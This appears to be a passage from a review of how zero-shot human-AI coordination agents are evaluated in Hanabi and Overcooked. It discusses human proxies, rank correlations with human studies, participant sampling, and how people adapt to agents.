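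The language model DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, averaged 5.43 when given only a description of the game and 9.91 when also given a description of the H-group conventions. Each average comes from only 100 games, but the difference suggests that the test partly measures familiarity with one community's conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues reply that players mix and adapt these conventions, so the data still contain a variety of styles. However, the two proxies play well with each other, so an entrant in the two-player game effectively faces one family of compatible partners.

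The recorded games may also leave out poor play. Bard and colleagues noticed that people online often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach. The lowest score in the released two-player games is 13, so none ended with all three lives lost. A proxy trained on such games sees few examples of what people do when a partnership is going badly, as often happens with an unfamiliar agent.

All the checks on whether the proxies resemble people used games between people or between artificial players that had learned from people. None tested how the proxies respond to a partner with unfamiliar conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues consider games between people and the proxies the ultimate test, but leave them to future work.

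### Do artificial tests predict human results?

Proxies and other artificial partners are useful for choosing an agent if they rank agents as people do. ZSC-Eval's human study allows a direct comparison. Wang and colleagues recruited 152 people through a university platform and obtained valid data from 145. Each played one game of about a minute with each of seven agents in two kitchens, in random order. The agents wore coloured hats, and participants did not know which method had trained each one.

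Wang and colleagues then compared the human ranking with rankings from three kinds of artificial partner. Their table covers five methods:

| Kitchen | Partners | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | People | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Coordination Ring | ZSC-Eval | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Coordination Ring | Human proxies | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
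| Coordination Ring | Self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Counter Circuit | People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Counter Circuit | ZSC-Eval | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Counter Circuit | Human proxies | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Counter Circuit | Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

The last column is Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a method's two ranks and n is the number of methods, then

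r = 1 − 6 Σ d² / ( n(n² − 1) ).

With self-play partners in Counter Circuit, HSP and COLE each move three places and the other methods keep their ranks. The squared rank differences add up to 9 + 9 = 18, so r = 1 − 108/120 = 0.10. With human proxies, HSP and MEP each move two places, so the squared differences add up to 8 and r = 0.60.

Wang and colleagues conclude that ZSC-Eval's results are the closest to human evaluation. The figures support this, but five methods provide very little evidence. Of the 120 ways to order them, 5 have a correlation of at least 0.90 with the human ranking (the identical order and the four that swap two neighbours). A random ranking would therefore reach at least 0.90 about 4% of the time, and at least 0.60 17.5% of the time.

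Self-play also comes last in every row. Any sensible test would probably rank it last, so this agreement hardly distinguishes the tests. If self-play is excluded, the correlations in Counter Circuit become 1.00 for ZSC-Eval, 0.20 for human proxies and −0.80 for self-play agents. In Coordination Ring they become 0.80, 0.80 and 0.40. A random ordering of the four remaining methods would reach at least 0.80 one time in six.

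ZSC-Eval's whole advantage over human proxies comes from Counter Circuit, where the proxies ranked MEP first and HSP third, while people ranked HSP first and MEP third. The proxies may be poor there, since Carroll and colleagues had already found that imitation produced a very poor model of people in that kitchen. The overlap between ZSC-Eval's partners and HSP's training partners did not visibly distort HSP's rank in Counter Circuit, since people also ranked it first. In Coordination Ring, ZSC-Eval ranked HSP one place higher than people did.

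The human ranking is also only an estimate. Ranks do not show whether two methods differ by one soup or by a tenth of a soup. If HSP and FCP scored nearly the same with human partners in Counter Circuit, another 145 participants might have reversed their order, which would have made ZSC-Eval's correlation 0.90. The evidence against self-play partners is somewhat stronger, since they did worse than both alternatives in both kitchens.

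### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

Later studies usually test whether a new method beats older ones with people, and few compare whole rankings. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, tested an agent called TALENTS with 119 people. TALENTS sorts recorded partners into types, learns a response to each type, and updates its estimate of the current partner's type during a game. Each participant played four-minute rounds with TALENTS, with GAMMA, which trains with partners from a generative model, and with a best response to a fixed population.

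TALENTS had the highest average score both with people and with artificial partners that had their own preferences. Participants rated its teamwork as more fluent and trustworthy than that of the population best response. Judging by the degrees of freedom in the published tests, the score analysis included about 86 people and the fluency and trust analyses about 64, presumably because Li, Shi and colleagues excluded inactive participants and people who failed attention checks.

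In Forced Coordination, one of the three kitchens used with people, the methods ranked differently when tested with artificial partners. The population best response scored 70, GAMMA 41 and TALENTS 28. It is unclear whether the ranking would also reverse with human partners in this kitchen, because the published human scores combine all three.

SBC, the method that blocks states during training, came first in all five kitchens, both with human proxies and with the 40 people in the study by Kang and colleagues. People also collided with it least often per soup delivered and rated it highest for fluency. This is good evidence that testing with proxies identified the best method, but SBC was a clear winner, so the result does not show that such tests would rank closely matched methods correctly.

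*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* includes a plan for a more direct test, in which 100 people would play with agents whose cross-play scores are already known.

### Volunteers are a sample too

Study participants may differ from the people an agent will work with once deployed. ZSC-Eval's participants were between 18 and 35 years old, and almost half had already played the commercial Overcooked game. Strouse and colleagues recruited participants through a website for paid research. Neither group is likely to resemble the patients a care robot would help. Participants also play for points, and those in ZSC-Eval and TALENTS earned bonuses for good performance. Someone at home may care more about keeping the kitchen tidy than about the number of soups made.

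Excluding participants can widen the difference between the people in a study and an agent's partners in deployment. Researchers have good reason to remove people who stop responding, since they may have left the computer. But a deployed agent will also have partners who stop responding, and it needs to act sensibly when they do.

Players' skill also matters. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports a study in which Hanabi players did not know whether their partner was one of two agents or a human expert with more than 500 hours of experience. Across all players, both agents did better than the experts. The agents tended to do best with non-experts, while the experts had a clear lead when playing with other experts. Each group played few games, so the pattern is uncertain, but it suggests that the choice of volunteers could determine whether the agents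 or the experts do better overall.

Even a representative sample can miss rare partners. If 1% of users behave in a way that makes an agent fail, a study with 40 participants has a 67% chance of including none of them. If these users never volunteer, a larger study will not include them either.

### People who adapt

When an agent's test partner is a fixed policy, its expected score is the same in the first game and the hundredth. A person learns about the agent, so the score can change even if the agent does not. This change can be large in the matching game. Suppose a person starts with B and plays ten rounds with one of two agents, both of which start with A.

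| What the person does after starting with B | Agent always plays A | Agent copies the person's previous choice |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 0 | 9 |
| Changes to A after two misses in a row | 8 | 9 |
| Copies the agent's previous choice | 9 | 0 |

The copying agent does far better than the other agent when the person never changes. The difference almost disappears when the person gives way after two misses, which is similar to how Carroll and colleagues think people stepped aside for self-play agents that did not adapt. If the person copies immediately, the ranking reverses, because two copying players never match. A proxy that does not adapt would correctly predict only the first row.

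The score also doesn't show who adapted to whom. An agent that doesn't adapt to its partners can still score well because people work around it, and they may dislike the effort. This may be one reason preferences sometimes differ from scores, so it is useful to measure collisions and ratings as well as the number of soups.

A study's design determines how much adaptation it can detect. In most of these studies, each person plays with every agent. This makes the comparison less affected by differences between people, but habits learned with one agent can carry over to the next. Randomising the order spreads this effect across the agents without removing it. Carroll and colleagues avoided the carry-over by giving each person only one type of agent, but differences between the groups then add noise.

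Most of the Overcooked studies used games of about a minute, so they mainly measure first encounters. That suits an agent that meets a new person every few minutes, but a household robot may work with the same person for years, and how well they eventually work together then matters more than an awkward first minute. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people each played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a hand-written agent and two with a learning agent. The paper describes even this as a limited test of how cooperation develops over time, compared with long-term partnerships in which the tasks vary.
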